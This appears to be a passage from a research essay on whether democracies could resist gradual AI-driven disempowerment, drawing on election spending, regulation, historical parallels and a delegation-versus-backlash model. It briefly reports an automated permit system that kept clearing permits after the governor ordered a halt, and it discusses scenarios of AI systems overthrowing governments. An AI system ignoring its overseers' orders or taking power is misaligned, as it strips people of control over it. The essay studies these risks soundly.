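*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) calculated that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI funds lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by 4 November. The funds had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Much of the losing money probably came from cryptocurrency firms, because *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of AI funds' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. The losses therefore don't establish that voters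 are now immune to the AI industry's money, though they have encouraged that idea.

The AI funds had concentrated on party primaries, where fewer people vote. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. Of that, $21.3 million was spent for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written a state AI safety bill. Bores lost, though one race can't show that the money caused his defeat. Still, other legislators considering such a bill will know what happened to him.

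Political spending may also sway voters more on a complicated proposal than on a familiar one. On the same day voters turned against data centres, Californians appeared to have rejected a 5% wealth tax on billionaires. The state's technology leaders had funded the opposition, but Newsom and other prominent Democrats opposed the tax too, so an industry that loses an election can still have allies in the winning party.

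Much of this spending is about who gets to regulate AI. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for a national law to override many of them.

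Under that order, the proposed national law should not override state rules on child safety, data-centre infrastructure or state governments' own use of AI. Most of the local bans of 2026 would therefore survive. The national law would instead threaten state laws that restrict what private employers, lenders and insurers may automate, which limit delegation much more than the bans do. States could still keep people in charge of their own benefits offices, which is probably the safest place for campaigners to start.

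Voters seem to have punished some supporters of the 2025 provision. Democratic groups ran advertisements against Republicans who had voted for it, and Curi reports that Democrats who campaigned on AI policy unseated Republicans in four states. This is probably the most encouraging election result for the sceptics, because it concerned the power to make rules about AI rather than noise from cooling fans. The advertisements ran alongside many others, so it is hard to tell how many votes they changed.

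The federal government has shown that it can act quickly against an AI company. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly creates no licence requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice.

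This weakens the argument that governments can't control AI companies. If officials can take a model off the market within days, a future government could presumably enforce limits on what AI companies may sell. But public pressure played little visible part in this case, and the order regulates the release of models, not their use. According to The Information, the administration was also refusing in November to release information about the framework. Voters can hardly defend or improve the framework if they don't know what's in it.

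The boldest proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to a November article in *Reason*, the ban would reach today's AI. If so, it would remove some of the systems that people now delegate to. If the courts read it more narrowly, agencies and companies could keep handing decisions to any AI below the threshold, including most decisions about loans or dismissals, which don't require superintelligence.

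It is unlikely to become law soon. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills until he leaves office in January 2029, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the new Congress. In the meantime, the states will probably write most of the American rules.

### When competition undermines a rule

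Competition between countries threatens some limits on delegation much more than others. A rule about decisions that affect a country's own residents is fairly safe. If Spain requires a human judge to pass every criminal sentence, no foreign court can undercut it. If Spain requires a doctor to review refused insurance claims, the rule can cover every insurer that sells policies there, wherever its computers are.

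The pressure is greater where companies sell abroad. Suppose a country requires engineers to check every design that AI produces, and this adds 8% to the price of its machine tools. Its manufacturers will lose orders to countries without the rule. The government could tax imports whose designs weren't checked, but a customs officer can't tell by looking at a lathe whether an engineer checked its design. Armies are even harder to regulate, because a general who keeps people in command may fear losing a war.

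A democracy could thus keep humans making the decisions in its courts, welfare offices and hospitals, but not in its export industries and armed forces. Kulveit and colleagues would expect the losses to spread, since automated exporters would pay a growing share of the taxes that fund the courts. That seems plausible over several decades, but voters would have much longer to respond than in a simple race to the bottom.

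### Nuclear power and genetically modified crops

Democracies have often restrained profitable industries. Nineteenth-century factory laws, for example, limited working hours. Nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops are closer parallels to AI because people turned against the technology itself, and experts and companies told them they were mistaken.

| Restriction | How it came about | Did it last? |
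|---|---|---|
| Austria: no nuclear power | Referendum in 1978, won with 50.5% | Yes |
| Italy: no nuclear power | Referendums in 1987 and 2011 | So far, but the government began work on reversing it in 2025 |
| Sweden: close all reactors by 2010 | Referendum in 1980 | No, six still operate |
| Germany: close all reactors | Laws of 2002 and 2011, after protests from the 1970s onwards | Yes, the last closed in 2023 |
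| European Union: few GM crops grown | No new approvals from 1998 to 2004, national bans from 2015 | Mostly |

Austria had finished building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf when a tiny majority voted not to switch it on. Parliament then banned nuclear power, and the plant has stayed closed for nearly fifty years. So voters can stop a technology even after it has been built and paid for, and the result can last for decades even when the vote is close.

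Germany took much longer. Protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in 1975, and the last reactors closed 48 years later. A government of Social Democrats and Greens first passed a law to phase out nuclear power. A conservative government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed itself within months of the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan. To succeed, the movement needed its own political party and a disaster abroad. It could keep trying for decades because nuclear power did not weaken voters' ability to oppose it. If delegation to AI does weaken the means of response, its opponents will not have as much time.

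American states found a way around federal authority over nuclear power. In 1976, California banned new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of the waste. Federal law barred states from regulating nuclear safety, but the Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1983 because it accepted that California's reasons were economic. If Congress overrides state AI laws, states may try similar arguments, for instance that requiring human review is a matter of ordinary insurance or employment law.

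Europe's restrictions on GM crops show that restraint can survive trade pressure. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged Europe's refusal to approve new crops at the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delays broke trade rules. Europe had already begun approving some products again in 2004, but its farmers still grow only one GM crop, a type of maize grown mostly in Spain. Supermarkets helped by dropping GM ingredients when shoppers objected. But Europe imports millions of tonnes of GM soya each year for animal feed, so the restrictions limited what Europeans grew much more than what they used. Similarly, a state that banned data centres while its agencies rented AI from elsewhere would limit what it hosted much more than what it used.

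Both restrictions have loosened recently. EU negotiators agreed in December 2025 to relax the rules for many gene-edited plants, and Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out earlier that year. In the United States, Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy electricity for its data centres from a reactor at Three Mile Island, next to the site of the country's worst nuclear accident. A restriction that costs little in one decade can become expensive in the next, and AI's demand for electricity is raising the cost of restricting nuclear power.

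Delegation to AI would be harder to restrain than either technology. Inspectors can see a reactor from the road and identify GM maize with a laboratory test, but an office that hands its decisions to software looks the same from outside, and a person may still sign the letters. Only a few companies can build a reactor, develop a GM seed or, at present, build the most capable AI, but customers can already download weaker models and run them themselves.

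GM crops also offered shoppers almost nothing. As far as European consumers could tell, refusing them did not make food more expensive or worse-tasting. People who restrict AI, however, may have to accept noticeably slower hospital care and higher taxes.

The availability of substitutes may matter most. Germans could close their reactors because they had other power stations, and Europeans could refuse GM maize because farmers were still growing ordinary maize. The substitute for an AI system that decides benefit claims is a trained official, and most countries still have plenty of them, so a rule that keeps people in charge would be fairly easy to adopt today. Cleaner alternatives to nuclear power became cheaper while Germany debated the closures, but trained officials will become scarcer if governments stop hiring them.

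## Fourth check: would voters still have the means to act?

A law that keeps people in charge of decisions helps only if the government has reason to respect it and enough capable staff to carry it out. Delegation to AI could weaken both, by reducing the government's need for people's taxes, work and cooperation and by letting officials' skills fade. It could also leave voters with worse information and laws they cannot understand. There is some evidence that delegation already weakens skills, but most of the other effects are so far supported only by argument.

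### Why rulers concede

Much of the worry rests on the theory that ruling groups share power when refusing would cost them more. Suppose that granting workers the vote would cost a country's factory owners 10 units of wealth a year, and that refusing would bring a 50% chance of a general strike costing them 30. Refusing would cost 15 on average, so the owners grant the vote. If machines later do two thirds of the work, a strike would cost only 10 and refusing would cost 5 on average, so the owners would refuse even if the workers were just as angry.

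*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why elites extended the vote and finds support for several reasons of this kind. Rulers needed large armies, and most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around major wars. They needed taxes to pay for those wars, and industrialists needed educated workers. Von Knebel is less convinced that rulers feared revolt, since countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. But he left out revolutions and studied transitions that leaders started or helped along, which are the cases most likely to fit the theory.

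In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman examined every transition to democracy since 1800 and found that deliberate choice by rulers could help explain at most about a third of them. In the rest, rulers were trying to prevent democracy and blundered, for example by calling an election and losing it. This weakens the claim that people have the vote because somebody needed their work. The finding is less reassuring about the future. A blunder brings down a ruler only when voters, crowds or deserting soldiers can take advantage of it, so a ruler with automated police could probably survive more mistakes.

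Prosperity might also make the wealthy more willing to concede. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, points out that an extra dollar matters less to people as they get richer, so the wealthy mind redistribution less in a rich country. If automation made the factory owners so rich that a concession felt like a loss of 2 units instead of 10, they would concede even though they would now lose only 5 by refusing. This reasoning works well for money, but a company that would happily help pay for everyone's pension may still fight a law that lets voters switch off its systems, because that law threatens the source of its wealth.

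### Taxes and strikes

Taxes on labour are governments' largest source of revenue, according to Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*. They use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that these taxes can raise, as a share of national income:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks as the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, labour taxes can raise at most 46% of national income when capital takes 40% of income, and at most 18% when capital takes 80%.

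Irwin and colleagues want governments to replace some of this revenue with a surcharge on AI use, and to pass it before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The surcharge would help the budget, but it might make the political problem worse. A government that depends on taxing AI has a reason to want more delegation to AI, much as a state that depends on gambling taxes has a reason to tolerate casinos.

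None of this has happened on a large scale yet. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) reports that labour's share of American income fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. At that pace, it would take about 130 more years to reach 20%. In the eleven other industrialised countries studied, labour's share rose slightly on average between 1995 and 2021. So the argument about taxes depends on AI moving income from workers to owners many times faster than earlier technology did. If it does, people may not object at first, since Autor and Kausik estimate that the falling labour share raised American wages.

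The argument about strikes is similar. Boix notes that union membership in the United States has fallen from about a third of workers after the Second World War to around 10%, but most of that decline came long before capable AI. Workers who are hard to replace can still win limits on automation. Dockworkers won them because nobody else could unload the ships. They closed American ports from Maine to Texas for three days in October 2024, and the contract they ratified the following February keeps fully automated equipment out of those ports for six years.

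Strikes are less effective when employers can replace the strikers. In 1981, President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers while supervisors and military staff kept many flights going. The government then needed years to train replacements. If software had been able to direct the aircraft, the dismissals would have been far less disruptive. It is reasonable to infer from cases like this that AI will weaken strikes, but they don't prove it.

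### Officials and soldiers who can refuse

On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Protesters blocked their way, many soldiers and police moved slowly or avoided using force, and enough members got inside to vote against the decree within three hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the citizens' resistance and the passive conduct of the soldiers and police.

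This is good evidence that reluctance in the ranks can save a democracy. The claim that AI will remove that reluctance is much more speculative. Boix thinks a government may one day have a fully robotised police force, but no government can yet control a capital city with machines. Long before then, AI could do the office work of repression, such as drawing up lists of people to arrest, which also used to require many officials to cooperate.

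Human officials can also obstruct a newly elected government. A minister who wants to put people back in charge of benefit claims might get more help from software that follows instructions than from a department that prefers the current system. But the minister would need a way to change what the software does. The Texas regulator's filing system kept clearing permits after the governor had ordered a halt. Kulveit expects government AI to serve the institution more than the person in charge of it.

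### Shared information and laws people can understand

Dictators usually don't know who really supports them, so they have to rely on crude repression that can provoke the public. Boix argues that AI could help them find opponents early and target only those people, which takes fewer resources and is less likely to cause a backlash. China had 176 million surveillance cameras by 2017. Boix expects countries with strong democratic institutions to restrict such uses by law, so this evidence applies mainly to countries where voters had little power to begin with. In democracies, AI-assisted lobbying and political persuasion are probably more immediate threats to shared information.

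A commenter in *Also very rough response*, the discussion beneath Kulveit's reply to Davidson, gives a reason to think the public could resist propaganda. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, who was hostile to it, because few royalists were as witty. AI would make witty writing easy to produce. Even if groups that want people to stay in charge could fund only 1% of what AI produces, they might make that share as entertaining as the rest, and people might prefer it. This is a good reply to the fear that whoever spends most will win every argument. The reply is weaker when campaigners need facts that only a company or ministry holds, such as how often officials overrule the software.

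Delegation could also leave people with laws that nobody fully understands. In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters, and the councillor who proposed it revealed afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. His colleagues hadn't noticed, but they could all read the ordinance and could have repealed it the next week. The danger would come from laws that run to thousands of pages and change every month. Tax codes are already somewhat like this, and AI could make them longer. But AI could also explain them to anyone who asked, so it could either improve or worsen voters' understanding.

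### Losing the ability to take work back

Evidence from medicine suggests that people lose skills when they delegate. At four centres in Poland, doctors began using AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors there performed without AI, some before the centres introduced it and some after. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% afterwards. The study covered only a few months, and the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. Still, the doctors were experienced, and their detection rate fell quickly.

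Organisations can lose skills too. In the 2000s, the American government set out to refurbish some of its nuclear warheads and discovered that it no longer knew how to make Fogbank, a classified material inside them. It had kept few records, and nearly all the experts had retired or left. Engineers eventually made the material again, after at least a year's delay and at a cost of about $69 million. This supports the sceptics, because it shows that a government can recover a lost skill if it is determined enough. But the government could delay refurbishing the warheads, whereas a country that had forgotten how to run its courts or hospitals would need them to keep working while it trained new staff.

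Keeping a few skilled people may not be enough, because institutions take on more work when machines let them do it faster. Suppose 100 clerks decide 100,000 benefit claims a year. Once software takes over, the government starts checking every claim monthly instead of yearly, and claimants come to rely on payments that adjust quickly when their income changes. Returning these 1.2 million yearly decisions to humans without making the service worse would take 1,200 clerks, so the original 100 would be too few even if they had all stayed and kept their skills.

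Ordinary software already creates this kind of dependence. When the pandemic put millions of Americans out of work in March 2020, legislators considered tying extra unemployment benefits to each person's lost wages. Many states' computer systems were too old to make the calculation quickly, so Congress gave every recipient the same extra $600 a week instead. New Jersey's governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959. Congress had the legal authority, the votes and strong public support, but it had to choose a policy the computers could handle. It could still get money to people, so the dependence limited its choices without taking away its power to act.

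### What oil states show

Kulveit and colleagues compare an automated country to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil and so needs little from its people. Irwin and colleagues make the same comparison, naming Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and write that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent oil money on schools, hospitals and public-sector jobs for their citizens. Those citizens still cannot vote their governments out, so their position looks a lot like relative disempowerment.

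Autor and Kausik offer Norway as a counterexample, a democracy that puts its oil profits into a fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens. Norway may differ from Saudi Arabia because it was a democracy before it found oil. Norwegians had universal suffrage by 1913 and found oil in 1969, so voters and their representatives decided what to do with the money. Saudi Arabia was already an absolute monarchy when it found oil in 1938. If resource money mostly strengthens whoever is in charge when it arrives, then AI revenue should be fairly safe in countries that already hold free elections.

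Venezuela shows that this isn't a reliable rule. It became a lasting democracy only in 1958, decades after it began exporting oil, and remained one for about forty years. Elected leaders then used their control of the oil revenue to help dismantle that democracy. Political scientists also disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Michael Ross compared 113 countries in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that it did. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no such effect. Countries that depend on oil may have had weak institutions before they discovered it.

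Norway is also a much easier case than full automation would be. Most working-age Norwegians have jobs, ordinary taxes still pay for most public spending, and a general strike would bring the country to a halt. Oil added to what Norwegians produced, whereas AI might replace it. No democracy has had to survive when most of its people's work wasn't needed, so Norway shows only that voters can keep control of a large windfall while their work is still needed.

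Alaska gives some idea of how voters behave when a government pays them from such a windfall. The state has had no income tax since 1980, and it sends residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In a non-binding vote in 1999, 83% of voters opposed letting the state spend some of the fund's earnings on government. In 2016, the governor cut the dividend roughly in half anyway, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. His successor won office after promising larger payments but has struggled to deliver them. Alaskans still have elections and care a great deal about the payment, but they could not fully protect it. Their politics also now centers on its size, which is close to what Hadshar fears.

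### What happened to the kings

Davidson expects the people who formally control a state to keep their power as long as its AI is aligned. Kulveit doubts that formal power will continue to mean real power, citing the British monarchy. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from offices that collected customs in the thirteenth century. The king had a good deal of say over the money then but has almost none today. Prosecutions are also still brought in his name, as UK in Changing Europe's *The British Monarchy* (2023) notes.

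A commenter replied that kings did not lose power without noticing. Charles I of England fought Parliament and was executed. James II lost his throne, George III lost the American colonies, and Louis XVI of France was guillotined. Later British kings gave up their remaining power because they knew what could happen to them. On this view, the proper comparison is with AI systems violently overthrowing some governments and frightening the others into surrender, which is much closer to the usual picture of an AI takeover.

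The commenter is right about the great turning points, but the British monarchy also lost much of its remaining power quietly, because kings and queens stopped using it. No British monarch has refused to approve a law since 1708. William IV dismissed his prime minister in 1834 but had to take him back the following year after an election, and no monarch has tried it since. Hazell, in *The Role of Monarchy in Modern Democracy*, describes how convention leaves Europe's monarchs with little or no discretion over the powers they still formally hold. The constitutions of Denmark and Norway give their monarchs a formal role in government and Sweden's does not, but the difference is small in practice.

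The bloodshed is also weaker evidence for the sceptics than it first appears. Kings noticed what was happening, had every reason to stop it and fought wars over it, but they lost to people who controlled taxes and soldiers. This suggests that noticing isn't enough when somebody else controls the means to act. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, gave a less violent example in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. England's aristocrats owned the land, had all the political connections and watched the Industrial Revolution happen, but mostly missed out on the wealth it created.

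Two more recent cases show that a king's formal power depends on whether others obey him. In 1981, soldiers stormed Spain's parliament, and King Juan Carlos ordered the army to stay loyal to the constitution. Most commanders obeyed, and the coup collapsed. In 1990, King Baudouin of Belgium refused to sign a law allowing abortion. His ministers declared him unable to reign and signed it themselves, and parliament restored him to the throne the next day. An election result is also a kind of order, because it takes effect only if the people who have to carry it out choose to do so. The example of the kings therefore supports Kulveit's claim that a title can outlive the power behind it, but not the claim that such a loss would happen without anyone noticing or fighting back.

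### The vote does not depend on having a job

Sceptics can point to pensioners, who mostly do no paid work and cannot strike, but who vote, and few politicians dare to ignore them. In 2024, the British government took winter fuel payments away from about ten million pensioners. The following year, after heavy losses in local elections, it restored the payments to most of them. Ministers need votes to stay in office, and a vote from someone without a job counts as much as any other.

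Pensioners, however, are a minority in a country where most adults work. Their working children expect to grow old too, and the people who staff the polling stations and the army are not pensioners. Pensioners show that one group can keep its influence without being economically useful, but a whole electorate might not be able to. The vote could survive automation if mainly law and habit stop a government from ignoring an election, but it may not if the main restraint is fear that the country would stop working.

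Boix gives sceptics some evidence that law and habit do much to protect democracy in rich countries. Of 69 democratic breakdowns between 1800 and 2007, half happened in countries with incomes below $2,500 a head, a third between $2,500 and $5,000, and none above $10,000. However, researchers have classed Hungary, whose income is above $10,000 a head, as an autocracy from 2018. Boix also argues that politicians who fear losing office respond to whatever is hurting voters, if necessary by blocking a technology, so elections correct problems as they arise. He adds that this works only if the shock is not too sudden and politicians remain accountable.

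Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, describe how the correction could fail. Inequality gives the wealthy more influence and makes the public angrier, which weakens democracy, and a weaker democracy is less able to reduce inequality. They think a sudden loss of jobs to AI could speed up this cycle. The correction and the cycle could both operate in the same country, and which is stronger probably depends on whether voters get an effective response in the first few elections after the job losses.

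AI might also make voters better organised. Davidson suggests giving everyone an AI to represent their political interests, which could read every bill and alert them to the ones that matter. Wiblin objected to Duvenaud that unemployed people with capable AI assistants would have more time and ability to make trouble than ever. Duvenaud agreed, and said this was why governments would crack down. If 30% or 40% of people could spend all day blocking roads, he thinks the state would have to restrict their freedom or collapse. He also doubts that governments would let citizens have AI good enough to organise an effective protest.

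But 30% or 40% of the population is also a large bloc of voters, and a government that wanted to take away their freedoms would have to win the next election despite their opposition. Duvenaud's argument works best if the government has already stopped worrying about elections, which is the outcome the argument is supposed to explain. Boix found little evidence that digital tools had helped movements against authoritarian governments bring about democracy, which weakens the hope that technology will help the public organise. Citizens of a working democracy have a better chance, since they can organise legally.

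### How often declining democracies recover

The best numbers on whether people can regain lost political power come from a January 2025 V-Dem brief by Marina Nord and Staffan Lindberg. V-Dem is a research institute at the University of Gothenburg that measures democracy around the world. Nord and Lindberg count an episode of "autocratization" when a country becomes significantly less democratic. Democracy breaks down if the country becomes an autocracy, including one that still holds elections. In a "U-turn", the country becomes democratic again soon afterwards, usually at about its earlier level.

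| Declines that began in a democracy | 1900–2023 | 1994–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 99 | 64 |
| Democracy broke down | about 80% | 84% of the 49 with a known outcome |
| Recovered in a U-turn | 46% | 42% |

Most democracies that start to decline break down, but nearly half recover. Those that recovered halted the decline within four years of its start, on average, and reversed it within six. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy has returned to its earlier level after a decline lasting more than ten years. Most recent recoveries relied on some combination of independent courts, fair elections, a united opposition and mass protest.

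The recoveries may not last, and a recovery that soon fails gives voters little lasting control. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, counted how many restored democracies kept their regained level for at least five years. Before 1994, 81.8% did. Since then, only two (10.5%) have, Mali and Malawi, and both stopped being democracies in the sixth year. The paper also makes a much less damaging objection, that 36 of the 68 U-turns between 1900 and 2022 began and ended in countries that weren't democracies. This doesn't affect the 46% in the table, which covers only declines that began in democracies.

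Their explanation for these failures applies quite well to AI. Outgoing governments leave behind laws and loyal appointees that block reform. In Poland, judges and a president allied with the party that lost in 2023 obstructed the new government's attempts to undo that party's changes. A government elected to limit delegation might similarly inherit ten-year software contracts and departments without trained staff. New leaders also tend to keep the excessive powers they inherit, as Bianchi and colleagues argue happened in Zambia after 2021. This is another reason a party might soften its opposition to AI once in office.

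The 46% does not measure the chance that voters could reverse gradual disempowerment, because the people who achieved these U-turns had leverage that voters might lack by then. They could still strike, their countries still needed their taxes, and human soldiers could still refuse orders. Reversal would also be harder with AI because there would be no autocrat to vote out, though it would be easier in that nobody would be jailing the opposition or rigging the count.

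The ten-year limit is just as hard to transfer. It reflects how long autocrats typically need to fill the courts and election commissions with their supporters. A society might take much longer to forget how to run its own tax office, or much less time if the office stopped hiring and most of its experienced staff were close to retirement.

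## Putting the checks on a timeline: a worked model

Whether voters could stop gradual disempowerment depends on how quickly they respond and how much power they still have when they do. A small model can show how these two factors interact and what would have to be true for each side of the debate to be right. Its parameters are invented, so it can't predict whether disempowerment will happen.

Let d be the share of a society's important decisions that people have delegated to AI, from 0 to 1. Without resistance, it grows like this:

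d′ = r·d(1 − d)

Here d′ is the change in d per year, and r sets the speed. Delegation grows slowly at first, when organisations have few examples to copy, and again near the end, when few decisions remain to hand over. If r is 0.5, delegation takes almost nine years to go from 10% to 90%.

The odds at a given level of delegation are the share of decisions that AI makes divided by the share that people make, so at 80% delegation they are 4. Without resistance, the natural logarithm of the odds rises by r every year. The time in years between two levels is therefore the difference between the logarithms of their odds, divided by r.

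The model now adds a backlash of strength k = 2.5, which represents the combined effect of votes, strikes and laws in reversing delegation. The backlash starts only after people have had time to notice, organise and legislate. Rules that hold make k larger. Whether the backlash keeps its strength as delegation grows depends on the means people have to respond.

### A backlash that keeps its strength

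If delegation does not weaken the backlash at all, then:

d′ = d(1 − d)(r − k)

Since r − k is −2, delegation falls whenever the backlash is under way. If voters start when delegation is at 90%, they get it back to 10% in 2.2 years, and if they start at 99%, they need 3.4 years. They can succeed however late they begin, as long as k is larger than r.

This fits the claim in *How to Count AIs* that humans will retain the power to vote and regulate. If that power stays intact, the only harm in waiting is that people have to live with the results in the meantime.

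### A backlash that delegation weakens

Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to become less responsive as they stop needing people's support. The simplest way to represent this is to multiply k by the share of decisions that people still make:

d′ = d(1 − d)[r − k(1 − d)]

The backlash cancels growth when k(1 − d) = r, which means d = 1 − r/k, or 80%. Below 80%, the backlash pushes delegation back towards zero. Above 80%, the same backlash only slows the growth, so 80% is the point of entrenchment.

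Delegation takes about 4.5 years to rise from 30% to 80% in this model. The odds rise from 3/7 to 4, a factor of 9.33, and dividing the natural logarithm of 9.33, which is 2.23, by 0.5 gives the number of years. Voters who notice at 30% therefore have about 4.5 years to get an effective response under way, while those who notice at 60% have about two.

In a country that votes every four years, 4.5 years is very little time. If people notice the problem just after an election, they may have to wait four years to change the government, and the new government then has six months to pass a law and start enforcing it.

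Noticing earlier adds about as much time as fighting harder. Doubling k to 5 moves the point of entrenchment from 80% to 90%, which adds 1.6 years, while noticing at 15% instead of 30% adds 1.8 years.

### A backlash that also feeds on grievance

Davidson argues that people's incentive to resist grows as disempowerment gets worse. To include this, multiply the backlash by d as well, so that people have little to be angry about while AI makes few decisions:

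d′ = d(1 − d)[r − k·d(1 − d)]

The backlash now cancels growth when d(1 − d) = r/k = 0.2, which happens when d is about 28% or 72%. Below 28%, delegation grows because few people object. Between 28% and 72%, the backlash outweighs growth and pushes delegation back down to 28%. Above 72%, people are angrier than ever but have too little power left to stop delegation from growing.

If voters respond promptly, delegation settles near 28% and never gets close to 72%. But without effective resistance, it rises from 28% to 72% in about 3.8 years, and any backlash that starts after that fails.

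A weak backlash fails no matter when it starts. Since d(1 − d) is never more than a quarter, the backlash is never stronger than k/4. If k is less than 4r (2 here), voters can slow delegation but can't halt it at any level.

Even a successful backlash can be very slow. If voters start resisting when delegation reaches 70%, just in time to reverse it, they need nearly eight years to bring it back to 60%, although it rose from 60% to 70% in less than one year. They would have to keep electing governments that resisted delegation for about two terms, despite seeing little progress.

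The exact levels mean little, because multiplying by d makes the whole backlash weaker. With k = 10, the backlash would peak at the same strength as in the previous version. Delegation would then settle at 5% and run away only above 95%, and voters would have more than eleven years to act.

### What the two sides would have to show

In the last version, the strength of the backlash depends on grievance multiplied by capacity. When delegation rises from 20% to 21%, grievance grows by 5% and capacity shrinks by only about 1%, so the backlash gets stronger. When delegation rises from 80% to 81%, grievance grows by about 1% and capacity shrinks by 5%, so it gets weaker. The dispute is therefore about whether grievance grows faster than capacity shrinks, and whether people act before that reverses.

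Grievance can grow faster than delegation. Chueri and Törnberg argue that political conflict over a technology can begin before anyone knows who will gain or lose from it. Jedlička adds that movements can spread quickly even when the problems behind them grow slowly, and that people may react to AI they only expect. Such an early reaction would keep delegation well below 28%.

But Jedlička also describes a possible bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and incomes depend on AI's continued growth. If their numbers rose with delegation, they would offset some of the extra grievance. Delegation might also cause little extra grievance if it left people comfortable, as in relative disempowerment.

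Capacity may not fall to zero either. Suppose that votes still count when nobody needs the voters' work, and that this keeps capacity at 25% or above. In the version where delegation weakens the backlash, the backlash's strength would then never drop below 0.625. That is more than the 0.5 needed to stop growth, so there would be no point of entrenchment. Sceptics therefore need to show only that voters will keep more than r/k of their power, or 20% in this example.

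### Slow organisations give voters more time

All these results depend heavily on how fast delegation spreads. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that the speed of human and organisational change will matter more for how fast society changes. In medicine, for instance, AI may find promising drugs sooner, but clinical trials would still take years. If they are right, r could be much lower than AI's capabilities suggest.

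Halving r does much more than double the time available. It slows delegation and also lets voters win from a later starting point. The table keeps k at 2.5:

| Speed (r) | Weakening backlash: point of entrenchment | Time left after noticing at 30% | With grievance: where delegation settles | Time from there to the point of entrenchment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 90% | 12.2 years | 11% | 16.5 years |
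| 0.5 | 80% | 4.5 years | 28% | 3.8 years |
| 1 | 60% | 1.3 years | It never settles | None |

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. Electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and about half by around 1920, an r of roughly 0.15. At that speed, the version of the model with grievance would give voters more than thirty years.

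AI may well spread faster than electricity did. Manufacturers had to rearrange their factories to benefit fully from electric motors, but an office can give an AI system a login and some of its existing work.

Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving existing institutions for their own sake. They want to reform slow institutions, for example by finding faster ways to test drugs. In the model, such reforms could help or hurt voters. An agency that adopts new tools faster raises r, but a legislature that acts faster shortens the delay before a backlash takes effect. Voters would gain most if institutions wrote and enforced rules faster while delegation did not speed up.

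It is a serious mistake to use the speed at which AI improves as a value for r, because an AI system may be able to do a job for years before a ministry lets it. The research organisation METR reported in November 2026 that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, which would correspond to an r of 2.3. With that value, in the version of the model where delegation weakens the backlash, entrenchment would come at about 8% delegation, before voters had much chance to respond.

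*The enrichment paradox* comes close to making this mistake. In its simulation, human skill collapses once AI reaches about 85% of expert ability. The paper then compares AI models with human experts on four tests, including a medical licensing exam and a bar exam, and gives GPT-4 an average of 86%. On that basis, the world crossed the threshold in March 2023. Part of the paper's evidence that high scores lead to delegation is that programmers accepted 34% of an AI assistant's suggestions, up from 30% six months earlier, but they still rejected about two thirds. The paper does acknowledge that its threshold is an untested hypothesis.

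### How published models treat institutions

Several published models describe similar dynamics in more detail. Their conclusions differ partly because the public can do different things in each model.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) treats the choice between checking an AI's work and accepting it unchecked as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two law firms use AI to draft contracts. If both check the drafts, each earns 3. If only one checks, it earns 0 and its faster rival earns 5. If neither checks, clients lose confidence and each earns 1. Whatever its rival does, a firm earns more by not checking, so neither checks and both earn 1. Hila calls this delegation lock-in when it spreads through a society, because users who keep checking are at a disadvantage once most others have stopped.

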